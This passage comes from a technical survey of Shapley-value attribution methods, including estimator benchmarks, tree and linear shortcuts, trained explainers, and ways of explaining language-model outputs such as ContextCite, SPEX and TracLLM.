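| RegressionMSR | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 |

The models' outputs have different scales, so errors can be compared only within a column. For the cancer model, the square roots of the mean squared errors give a typical error per Shapley value of about 0.010 for permutation sampling, 0.006 for LeverageSHAP and 0.002 for OddSHAP. Permutation sampling's mean squared error is 26 times OddSHAP's. This error is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, so permutation sampling would need about 60,000 coalitions to match OddSHAP.

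OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight models, but RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on DistilBERT and on an image-recognition network with 16 patches. RegressionMSR did worse than plain permutation sampling on the cancer model. PolySHAP with groups of up to three features had about a thousandth of LeverageSHAP's error on a model of house prices with 15 features, but a slightly higher error on DistilBERT and the cancer model.

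FFD-RD had the lowest error on the cancer model, 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, less than a sixth of OddSHAP's. Zhou and others proposed this method in 2025. It evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. The assumption works well for most of the tree models but not for the neural networks. On DistilBERT, FFD-RD had more than twice the error of permutation sampling. The number of coalitions it needs grows with the square of the number of features.

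FFD-RD's results are a reason for caution about the whole benchmark. Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues could compute these for the two neural networks by evaluating every coalition, because there were at most 16 features. For models with 30 or more features, they relied on TreeSHAP, so all of those models were tree ensembles. OddSHAP and RegressionMSR also use trees as surrogates, which may suit such models well. The benchmark doesn't show whether OddSHAP would have the same advantage on a neural network with 100 features.

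The table counts coalitions, each of which requires one model evaluation per background row. The tabular models used 50 background rows, so a user who treated the cancer model as a black box would need 2,281 × 50, or about 114,000, evaluations for each explanation.

Most of OddSHAP's advantage comes from including interactions, since without them it is the same as LeverageSHAP. With 10,000 coalitions and about 1,000 terms, including interactions reduced the mean squared error at least sixfold on every model, and 62-fold on the cancer model. Including too many interactions made the estimates worse again, because the regression began to overfit the sample.

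### When is it worth choosing coalitions one at a time?

All the estimators above treat coalitions of the same size alike when they sample, which can waste evaluations. If only three of 20 features interact, it makes sense to concentrate on coalitions that show how those three combine, but identifying those three requires some model outputs first.

*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses previous results to choose each coalition. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts v(S) for every coalition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The surrogate assumes that coalitions sharing most of their features have similar outputs, and it estimates from the data how much difference each feature makes. At each step, ShaplEIG evaluates the coalition that should most reduce its uncertainty about the Shapley values, then refits the surrogate.

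ShaplEIG adapts to the model only because it refits the surrogate. With a fixed surrogate, the uncertainty would depend only on which coalitions the method had already evaluated, not on their outputs, so ShaplEIG could plan every evaluation in advance.

In tests on 15 tasks with up to 512 evaluations, ShaplEIG was the most accurate method overall. But refitting took up to two minutes per step with 16 or fewer features, and up to 25 minutes with around 100. Such delays are hard to justify for an ordinary prediction and make sense only if each evaluation is very slow or expensive, as when v(S) is the accuracy of a model that has to be retrained on each coalition.

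*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this overhead. Its method evaluates coalitions in pairs and models only the odd part of v, which gives the same information about the Shapley values from half as many data points. It also refits the surrogate only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. For 2,048 evaluations of a model with 101 features, these and other changes reduced the overhead from 18 hours to less than a minute. Across the 15 models tested, ShapleyOG was 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG and about as accurate on average.

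ShapleyOG also had a lower average error than OddSHAP and the other non-adaptive methods at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many evaluations. But it came second or third on some models with 20 or fewer features.

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how long a coalition takes to evaluate. If ShapleyOG needs 2,048 coalitions where OddSHAP needs 4,096, then at 0.1 seconds per coalition it saves about 205 seconds of evaluation but adds roughly a minute of overhead. At 0.01 seconds, it saves only 20 seconds, less than the overhead. This estimate is consistent with the experiments, in which OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner at 0.01 seconds per coalition, while ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time at 0.1 seconds or more.

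Background data can move a fast model past this threshold. If a model takes one millisecond per row and processes rows one at a time, 100 background rows bring the time per coalition to 0.1 seconds. But the overhead recurs for every prediction, because each prediction has its own value function. If the overhead is one minute per prediction, explaining 1,000 predictions one after another would add about 17 hours, not counting model evaluations.

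## When can repeated model evaluations be avoided?

There are two ways to explain a prediction without running the model thousands of times. For linear models and most ensembles of decision trees, a program can calculate exact Shapley values from the model's parameters. For other models, a developer can train a second network to predict the explanations, which moves most of the evaluations into a one-off training stage. Neural networks generally don't allow exact calculation, so their users have to choose between sampling, approximate shortcuts and a trained explainer.

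### Linear models

Suppose a model computes f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d, and let x̄ⱼ be the average of feature j in the background data. For a linear model, the interventional value function amounts to replacing each missing feature with its average:

v(S) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ (over the features in S) + Σ wⱼx̄ⱼ (over the rest)

When feature i joins a coalition, only one term changes, from wᵢx̄ᵢ to wᵢxᵢ. The change is the same for every coalition, so it is also the average change:

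φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

Lundberg and Lee's Linear SHAP calculates a linear model's Shapley values from its weights and the features' values and averages, without evaluating the model. If a model adds €2,000 to the predicted price of a flat for each square metre, and the average flat has 80 square metres, then a flat with 100 gets a Shapley value of +€40,000 for its size.

Lundberg and Lee give b as the starting value to which users add the scores, which is correct only if the terms wⱼx̄ⱼ sum to zero. In general, the starting value is the model's average output, b + Σ wⱼx̄ⱼ. The formula applies only to an output that is linear in the features. In a logistic regression, the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are linear in the features, so Linear SHAP is exact for the log-odds but not for the probability p.

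### How TreeSHAP works

A decision tree sends each input down a series of branches to a leaf, which holds the output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a tree that splits patients first by fever and then by cough. The tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The training patients are divided equally among the four leaves, so the average predicted risk is 20.

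TreeSHAP, the algorithm they introduced, has its own way of handling a missing feature. At a split on that feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. For a patient with both symptoms, this gives:

| Known features | v |
|---|---|
| neither | 20 |
| fever | 40 |
| cough | 40 |
| both | 80 |

Fever adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30, and cough's is the same.

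TreeSHAP gets this answer without listing the coalitions. It treats each leaf separately and adds up the results, as linearity allows. A leaf contributes its output multiplied by one factor for each feature on the path to it. If the feature is known, the factor is 1 when the patient's value leads towards the leaf and 0 when it doesn't. If the feature is unknown, the factor is the branch's share of training rows, here 1/2. In this example, only the leaf with an output of 80 makes a nonzero contribution. Features that aren't on the path are dummies, so adding 98 columns that the tree never used would raise the number of coalitions to 2^100 without changing the calculation.

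As TreeSHAP moves down a path, it keeps a list with one entry for each coalition size. Each entry holds the combined weight of all coalitions of that size that reach the current point. The sizes have to stay separate because the Shapley formula weights them differently. At the leaf, TreeSHAP removes each feature's effect from the list in turn. Removing fever leaves only cough, whose factor is 1/2 in the coalition of size zero and 1 in the coalition of size one. The two sizes have equal weight here, so the average is 3/4. Knowing about the fever raises its own factor from 1/2 to 1, so its Shapley value is 80 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 30.

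A path of depth D has at most D features, and removing each one means updating a list of about D entries, so the work per leaf is proportional to D². For T trees with L leaves each, the running time is O(TLD²). Evaluating every coalition of d features directly takes O(TL·2^d). With 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, TLD² is about 100 million, while TL·2^d is about 10^36. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP explained a prediction of such a model in 0.08 seconds.

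The older Saabas method for trees is even faster. It follows only the patient's own path and credits each split with the change in the average output. In the example, the average rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and to 80 at the cough split, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Because the method uses a single ordering of the features, Lundberg and colleagues show, a feature's score can fall even when the model relies on it more. Suppose the model adds 10 points for every patient with a cough, and the new tree splits on cough first. The average now goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough's score falls from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

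TreeSHAP's original treatment of missing features has a similar weakness when features are correlated. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) note in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that this treatment can explain equivalent trees differently. Suppose 40% of the training patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only fever, and 10% have only cough. The tree that splits on fever first gives fever 36 and cough 12. A tree that splits on cough first computes the same risks but gives fever 12 and cough 36. Interventional SHAP gives each symptom 24 for both trees, because it depends only on the trees' outputs. TreeSHAP's interventional version takes longer because it processes the background data.

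### Faster methods for trees

Linear TreeShap, from 2022, reduced the running time for each tree from O(LD²) to O(LD). According to *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), it is faster because it first adds up the information from all leaves below a branch, then applies the Shapley weights once per branch. But Wettenstein and colleagues say rounding errors make Linear TreeShap unreliable.

Their own method, Quadrature-TreeSHAP, avoids the list of coalition sizes. Suppose each of the other features on a path is known with probability p. If we average over all values of p from 0 to 1, every coalition size becomes equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. In the example, cough's average factor at a given p is (1 − p) × 1/2 + p × 1 = 1/2 + p/2. Averaging this over p gives 3/4, the same as before.

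With more features, the expression to average is a product of several such factors, so it is a polynomial in p. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, finds its exact average from its values at a few well-chosen points. A path with D distinct features needs about D/2 points, but Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight were enough in practice to reach the precision of the computer's arithmetic. On 12 benchmark models, their method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. The developers of XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles, have merged it for the release after version 3.2.0.

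The same averaging works for any model that multiplies one factor per feature, or adds up such products. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models including the Cox model, which predicts how soon an event such as death will happen. For a survival problem with 396,065 features, an exact explanation took about five minutes on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of up to one millionth in each value cut the time to 0.36 seconds. The method calculates in advance how many points guarantee the chosen accuracy, apart from rounding errors.

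Interventional SHAP on trees is slow to compute when the background dataset is large. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) presents WOODELF, which combines the trees and the whole background dataset into one logical formula for each prediction. On an ordinary processor, it explained 3 million rows against 5 million background rows in 162 seconds, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method. A method that treated the trees as a black box would need 15 trillion model evaluations to evaluate just one coalition per prediction.

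### Deep SHAP, an approximation for neural networks

A neural network is built from simple components, and the Shapley values for each component are easy to calculate. Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, combines them into approximate values for the whole network. For each component, it divides an input's Shapley value by the difference between the input and its average. The result is a multiplier, the change in output per unit of change in input. Deep SHAP then multiplies these from the output back to the features, as in the chain rule.

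A single ReLU unit shows why the result is only approximate. A ReLU passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit computes the larger of 0 and x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, both baseline values are 0, and the input is (1, 1). The sum rises from −2 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. Deep SHAP gives 1/3 to x₁, which added 1 to the sum, and 2/3 to x₂, which added 2. But neither feature changes the output by itself, so the exact Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sarpong and Commey describe Deep SHAP as exact for linear models and for linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline, but this example shows that the claim about ReLU layers is too strong. For more complex networks, they too regard it as a heuristic.

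### Which models allow fast exact calculation?

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Marzouk and colleagues proved that interventional and fixed-baseline SHAP are tractable for decision trees, tree ensembles used for regression, and linear regression. Their proof covers data from a hidden Markov model, a probability model that can represent many kinds of dependence between features, whereas the usual TreeSHAP algorithm handles only averages over an actual dataset.

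They also proved that exact calculation is hard for several kinds of neural network, even with a fixed baseline, and for tree ensembles that classify by vote. Some of these problems are NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would provide one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Others are #P-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as counting the solutions of any such problem.

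In a regression ensemble, the Shapley values are sums or averages of the individual trees' values. Majority voting breaks this linearity because, in a vote among three trees, one tree's vote changes the result only if the other two disagree. A forest that averages its trees' probabilities is therefore much easier to explain exactly than one that reports only the majority class.

A threshold has the same effect on linear models. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, list exact SHAP as #P-hard even for a single linear classifier with independent features. The simple formula derived above applies to the weighted sum, but the classifier outputs only whether that sum passes a threshold, so v(S) depends on how many combinations of the missing features take the sum past the threshold. For voting ensembles of trees, they found that using only a few trees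 removes the hardness, but making each tree small does not.

These results concern exact values in the worst case, so they don't rule out accurate estimates or fast methods for particular networks. They rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if standard but unproved conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, are true. NP-hardness also doesn't prove that a problem needs exponential time. The proof that an unknown function needs all 2^d evaluations doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, but it applies only to methods that can't use the model's internal structure.

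*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies binarised neural networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output is −1 or +1. Exact interventional SHAP takes polynomial time for these networks if their width (the number of neurons in a layer) stays below a fixed limit, but the polynomial's exponent may increase with that limit. If the network is also sparse, meaning that each neuron switches on once a small, fixed number of its inputs match its weights, the exponent no longer depends on either limit. The problem remains hard if only the number of layers is restricted. Most networks in use are hundreds or thousands of neurons wide and aren't binarised, so these results don't yet make their explanations faster to compute.

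### Training a network to predict explanations

An amortised explainer is a network that takes an input and returns its Shapley values in a single forward pass. The obvious way to train one would be to calculate exact values for thousands of inputs and use them as examples, but that would be extremely expensive. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid this by using KernelSHAP's regression error as the training objective:

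loss = average of [v(S) − v(no features) − Σ φᵢ(x)]²

The sum runs over the features in S, and φᵢ(x) is the explainer's score for feature i. At each step, FastSHAP draws an input and a class, and samples some coalitions according to the Shapley kernel. It compares the total score of the features in each coalition with the actual change in the model's output, then adjusts the explainer to reduce the difference. FastSHAP trains one network to fit all inputs, whereas KernelSHAP solves a separate regression for each. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the lowest possible loss gives the exact Shapley values, provided the scores satisfy efficiency.

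FastSHAP can enforce efficiency by sharing any shortfall equally among the features. In the sickness-score example, the scores should sum to 2. If an explainer gives fever 0 and cough 1, the correction adds 1/2 to each, giving 1/2 and 3/2. The exact values are 1 and 1, so the correction reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never makes the estimates worse overall, because the exact values lie on the plane of scores with the right total and the correction moves the estimates to the nearest point on that plane.

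By default, FastSHAP also trains a second network to predict the model's output from an input with features missing. Each v(S) then takes one forward pass instead of one per background row, which speeds up training. The second network approximates the conditional value function, so a user who wants interventional values has to change the default.

On tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP's scores with those from KernelSHAP run until its estimates converged. To match FastSHAP's accuracy on three of the datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations, while permutation sampling with paired orderings needed 200 to 500. FastSHAP may therefore not be accurate enough to rank features with similar scores.

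### How many explanations repay the training?

Jethani and colleagues also timed the methods on two collections of images, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The last two rows divide FastSHAP's training time by the time it saves per image:

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP training (minutes) | 694 | 146 |
| FastSHAP, 1,000 images (minutes) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 images (minutes) | 454 | 1,090 |
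| Deep SHAP, 1,000 images (minutes) | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Images to repay training, compared with KernelSHAP | about 1,530 | about 135 |
| Images to repay training, compared with Deep SHAP | about 130,000 | about 24,500 |

The comparison with KernelSHAP uses the library's default settings rather than matching the methods' accuracy. Jethani and colleagues had no exact Shapley values for the images, so they removed the highest-scoring patches and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. They also measured its accuracy with only those patches kept. FastSHAP did best on the removal test, but a version of KernelSHAP with the same value function as FastSHAP did better on the test that kept only those patches. These tests measure whether the highest-scoring patches matter to the classifier, not whether the scores are close to the Shapley values.

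According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the main advantage of a trained explainer is that developers do the computation for training, and users then get fast explanations. But the explainer describes one version of the model with one value function, so changing either requires new training.

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Stochastic Amortization* that explainers can also be trained on noisy estimates that take little compute. A network trained to minimise squared error on noisy examples learns their average, so random errors largely cancel if there are enough examples. Any consistent bias remains, and an estimator known to be biased gave poor results in their tests. They split images into 196 patches and trained an explainer on KernelSHAP estimates from only 512 coalitions per image. Its predictions were about as accurate as KernelSHAP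 with 10,000 to 40,000 coalitions, with errors measured against a KernelSHAP run of a million coalitions.

This approach can help even with a small dataset, because the noisy estimates used for training explain the same images the user wants explained. Covert and colleagues used 2,440 coalitions per image for KernelSHAP and 2,257 for the explainer's examples, with the difference accounting for the computation used in training. With total computation equal, the explainer was more accurate at every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images. The gains were smaller for LIME, whose scores vary more in scale from one input to another. Covert and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to know in advance how much computation the examples need for a given accuracy.

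### An explainer for vision-language models

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies amortised explanation to models that answer questions about images. Such a model may say that a banana is yellow because bananas usually are, even if the one in the picture isn't. The paper's value function measures how far a coalition of image regions and words moves the answer towards the one the model would give without the image. The paper combines the Shapley values into a single score for each answer, which is high if the text had more influence than the image.

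Their explainer, Seq2SHAP, reads the model's internal activations from a middle layer. A new explanation takes two passes through the large model, one with the image and one without, followed by one pass through the much smaller explainer. This took 0.13 seconds, compared with 23.37 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions. On a benchmark not used to train the explainer, the two methods' bias scores correlated at 0.989.

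However, KernelSHAP with only 200 coalitions took 3.3 seconds and had a slightly higher correlation of 0.994. Seq2SHAP's training examples also required 512 coalitions for each of roughly 9,800 questions, or about 5 million passes. With the same number of passes, KernelSHAP could explain about 3,300 answers using 1,500 coalitions each, or 25,000 answers using 200 each. Seq2SHAP therefore makes most sense when users need an explanation immediately or have very many answers to explain.

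The correlations are for the combined bias score, in which errors for individual words and image regions can cancel. To check the individual scores, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested some of the Shapley axioms on 32 new examples. The scores had the right total, but only because Seq2SHAP applies FastSHAP's correction. Seq2SHAP's scores for features that hardly affected the answer were about as small as KernelSHAP's, and its scores for nearly interchangeable features were closer to each other than KernelSHAP's. An explainer that gave every feature the same score would also pass the test for interchangeable features, so comparing the individual scores directly with a converged estimate would give stronger evidence.

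## What does it cost to explain a language model's output?

Explaining one answer from a language model can take anywhere from a few dozen model evaluations to more than 40,000. The number depends mainly on how finely the user divides the prompt and on whether the explanation includes interactions. Prompts often run to thousands of words, and each evaluation is a forward pass through a very large network, so a number of evaluations that is routine for a table with 20 columns can take hours. LIME and Shapley values also require a numerical output, but a language model produces text.

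### Turning an answer into a number

Most methods keep the model's original answer and measure its probability when part of the prompt is removed. A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the text before it. One forward pass over the prompt and the answer gives the probability of every token in the answer, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer.

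That product is usually tiny. If an answer has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its probability is about 0.000014. Methods therefore use a logarithmic scale. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the log-odds of the answer, while *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the average log-probability per token. The scale also affects what counts as an interaction. Suppose two sentences each make the answer ten times as likely, and together they make it 100 times as likely. The sentences interact in their effect on the probability, but not on its logarithm, because there the two effects add up.

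Some commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, but a user can still generate a new answer from each altered prompt and measure its similarity to the original answer. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) converts both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compares those. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. Generating new answers takes longer, because the model produces tokens one after another and a 50-token answer takes 50 successive passes. Similarity is also a rough measure, since adding "not" can reverse an answer while leaving most of its wording intact.

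### How finely to divide the prompt

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the missing parts, which shortens the prompt and reduces the compute each pass needs. Kang and colleagues replace each missing word with a placeholder token, which preserves the positions of the other words. Both choices work like a fixed baseline, so B is 1.

The size of the parts has a much larger effect on cost. Suppose a user asks a question about a 10,000-word report with 500 sentences, and every evaluation takes one second:

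| Feature | Number | Removing one at a time | KernelSHAP, default budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| word | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 6.1 hours |
| sentence | 500 | 8 minutes | 51 minutes |
| passage of 100 words | 100 | 1.7 minutes | 37 minutes |

One second per evaluation is a realistic assumption. Wang and colleagues removed 100-word passages one at a time from documents averaging about 11,200 words. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this took 192 seconds per document, or roughly 1.7 seconds per evaluation.

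Scoring individual words is harder than the KernelSHAP column shows. The default budget gives only 2.2 coalitions per word, versus about six per sentence and 22 per passage, so the word scores would be very noisy. Scores for whole sentences or passages are steadier but can't show which word within them mattered.

When removing one part of the text at a time, a program can save computation by reusing its results for everything before the missing part. Those results don't change, because most language models process text from left to right. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists this technique, known as KV caching, along with testing large sections before small ones and using a smaller model. It also studies how few model calls are needed to approximate all the one-at-a-time scores together, under an assumption about the model's stability.

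### ContextCite, a descendant of LIME

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.) identifies the sentences in a prompt that led a model to make a statement. These may differ from the sentences that support the statement, because a model can misread a sentence and make a statement that the sentence doesn't support.

The method follows LIME closely. It makes altered copies of the context by keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability, and records the log-odds of the original answer given each copy. It then fits a linear formula with Lasso and uses its coefficients as the sentences' scores. To explain one sentence of a long answer, it measures the probability of that sentence given the prompt and the part of the answer before it.

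Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every copy the same weight. With enough copies and no Lasso penalty, its scores would therefore approach Banzhaf values, which measure a sentence's average effect when about half the context is missing. The choice of score matters when the context is repetitive. Suppose four sentences state the same fact and any one of them is enough to produce the answer. Removing them one at a time gives each a score of zero. The Shapley value gives each a quarter of the effect. The Banzhaf value gives each an eighth, because a sentence has an effect only when the other three are all absent.

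ContextCite needs few copies because most sentences have almost no effect on a given statement. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Only two mattered, and 32 copies were enough to find them. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, but Lasso can if nearly all the coefficients are zero. For the 500-sentence report, 64 copies would take about a minute. The best settings listed in *RoPE-LIME* (2026), another adaptation of LIME to language models, used a similar number of copies, from 24 to 100.

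Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. With only 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on gradients, on how similar each sentence is in meaning to the answer, and on removing one sentence at a time. It also beat scores based on attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens. Attention scores came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

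This test favours ContextCite somewhat, because it fits almost the same quantity that the test measures. A more independent test used prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time.

### Finding interactions among 1,000 features

A linear formula can't represent the combined effect of words in a phrase like "never fails". In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", though neither is positive by itself. Scoring every combination of words quickly becomes impractical as the text gets longer. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle only around 20 features.

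Their method, SPEX, relies on most interactions being negligible. It writes the model's output as a Fourier transform, a sum with one term for each group of features. For the sickness score, let x be +1 if the patient has a fever and −1 otherwise, and let y be the same for cough:

score = 3 + x/2 + y/2 − 2xy

This formula reproduces all four rows of the table. To get a feature's Shapley value from such a formula, we take each group that contains the feature and has an odd number of members, and divide the group's coefficient by its number of members. We then add up the results and double the total. For fever, this gives 2 × 1/2 = 1.

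With 1,000 features there are 2^1,000 possible coefficients, so SPEX has to find the large ones without listing them all. It does this in three steps:

1. It chooses coalitions in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into 256 bins, so that the model's outputs reveal the sum of each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one of them.
2. It repeats the evaluations with certain features switched from present to absent or the reverse. Switching one feature reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains it. Switching each feature separately would identify the group but take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX switches many at once, in 55 patterns from an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals.
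3. It subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other bins that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, so the search continues.

SPEX uses three independent sets of bins. With 256 bins per set and about 1,000 features, it needs 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 evaluations, where 56 is the 55 patterns plus the original coalitions. With 16 bins per set, it needs 2,688 evaluations but can recover fewer interactions.

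Kang and colleagues measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output when random features were missing. An R² of 1 is perfect, and always predicting the average output scores 0. SPEX used 256 bins per set:

| Text | Features | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
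| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX's reported gain over methods that score features separately is up to 20%, which matches the result on the longest reviews. The gain varied considerably and was smaller on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, where SPEX scored 0.48 and Banzhaf values scored 0.44.

SHAP's negative results don't necessarily mean that its values were inaccurate, because even the exact Shapley values for the sickness score have an R² of −0.78 by this measure.

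In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are a flat list, so agreement with them shows that SPEX found relevant text but not that it identified how the model combined it.

In another example, Kang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. The problem ended with a remark that pulling the lever might strain a muscle. This remark should have made the right answer more obvious, but SPEX gave many of its words negative scores. As a more direct check than in the previous example, they removed the remark, and the model's accuracy rose from only 11.8% to 20.8%.

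### Fewer evaluations with boosted trees

SPEX would need 39,168 evaluations for the 500-sentence report, which would take almost 11 hours at one second each. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using another regularity. When a group of features, such as three words, has a strong joint effect, smaller groups within it usually do too. In samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one feature from a strong interaction were also among the strongest interactions.

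Boosted trees, which are added one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones, are good at learning this structure. ProxySPEX evaluates random coalitions, trains boosted trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. Keeping about 200 coefficients preserved nearly all of the trees' accuracy. RegressionMSR and OddSHAP also fit trees to a sample of coalitions, but they use them to estimate Shapley values.

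Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with α · d · log₂ d coalitions, where d is the number of features and α is between 2 and 8. For 100 features, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 coalitions, while they estimated that SPEX needs roughly 20,000. ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than Lasso, and matched SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations. Running time fell by less, about threefold for a small text model and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time.

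At these budgets, SPEX was often no better than Lasso. When the researchers removed the features that each method ranked as most influential, SPEX beat Lasso only on film reviews, even with α at 8. A user who can run only a few hundred evaluations is therefore probably better off with a linear method such as ContextCite. Even ProxySPEX's smallest tested budget would require about 9,000 evaluations for the 500-sentence report, or two and a half hours.

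Simulations by Butler and colleagues confirmed that ProxySPEX works less well when a large interaction occurs without smaller ones. ProxySPEX also introduces error by discarding small Fourier coefficients before it converts the rest into interaction scores. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents ProxySHAP, which avoids that loss by calculating the scores directly from the trees.

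Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, use interactions to study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of a task. They report that fine-tuning mostly removed unreliable interactions during roughly the first 1,000 steps, then added new ones that seldom appeared in other models. They also report that 50 to 150 interactions typically account for a model's output on one input, which supports the assumption behind SPEX. But the number of evaluations needed to extract interactions exactly grows exponentially with the number of features, so they treated only a sample of each prompt's words as features.

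### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. With methods that generate new answers, v(S) can therefore change every time the program evaluates the same S. Methods that score a fixed answer avoid this problem, but their explanations apply only to that answer.

In the sickness score example, the Shapley values can add up to the wrong total if the program gets different results for v(fever). Fever's value is half of (v(fever) − v(neither)) plus half of (v(both) − v(cough)), and cough's is the same with the symptoms swapped. When the two values are added, v(fever) cancels only if it is the same in both. If v(fever) is 5 when the program calculates fever's value but 6 when it calculates cough's, fever gets 1 and cough gets 1/2. These add up to 1.5 instead of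 2, which violates efficiency.

Naudot and colleagues compare two ways to handle the randomness in a language model's answers. Caching stores the first answer for each coalition and reuses it, so the values satisfy the efficiency, symmetry and dummy axioms. It also reduces the number of evaluations for ten features from about 10,000 to 1,024, but it can make the model look more predictable than it is. Generating a new answer each time keeps the randomness, but the values no longer satisfy the efficiency axiom.

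The other axioms offer less protection than they seem to, because they apply to the answers the program happened to receive. Even with caching, a symptom that has no effect on the model's behaviour will usually get a nonzero score, because the answers with and without it are separate random draws. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise, but Naudot and colleagues note that it doesn't restore efficiency if the program draws new answers each time. Storing and reusing each average would restore efficiency.

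A faster method calculates Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring features and keeps all the features outside the window in the input. With ten features and a window of three, it needs at most 64 model evaluations. However, if two sentences state the same fact but are too far apart to share a window, one stays in the input whenever the other is removed, so both can score zero.

In the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini suggested a disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. Cached values agreed with freshly sampled ones more consistently than the window method did, and removing one symptom at a time was the least consistent. The freshly sampled values were themselves random, and the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, was only 0.2. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models whose answers vary more. Explanations also take much more computation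 for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, since each evaluation may include all of that reasoning.

### Searching a long context

Users often want only the few passages that matter most. Wang and colleagues' method, TracLLM, finds them by elimination. To find five passages out of 200, it starts with eight groups of 25 and estimates each group's Shapley value by permutation sampling. It keeps the best five groups, splits each in half, and repeats until every group is a single passage. With five orderings per round, this takes at most about 290 evaluations, compared with about 1,000 for estimating all 200 values directly.

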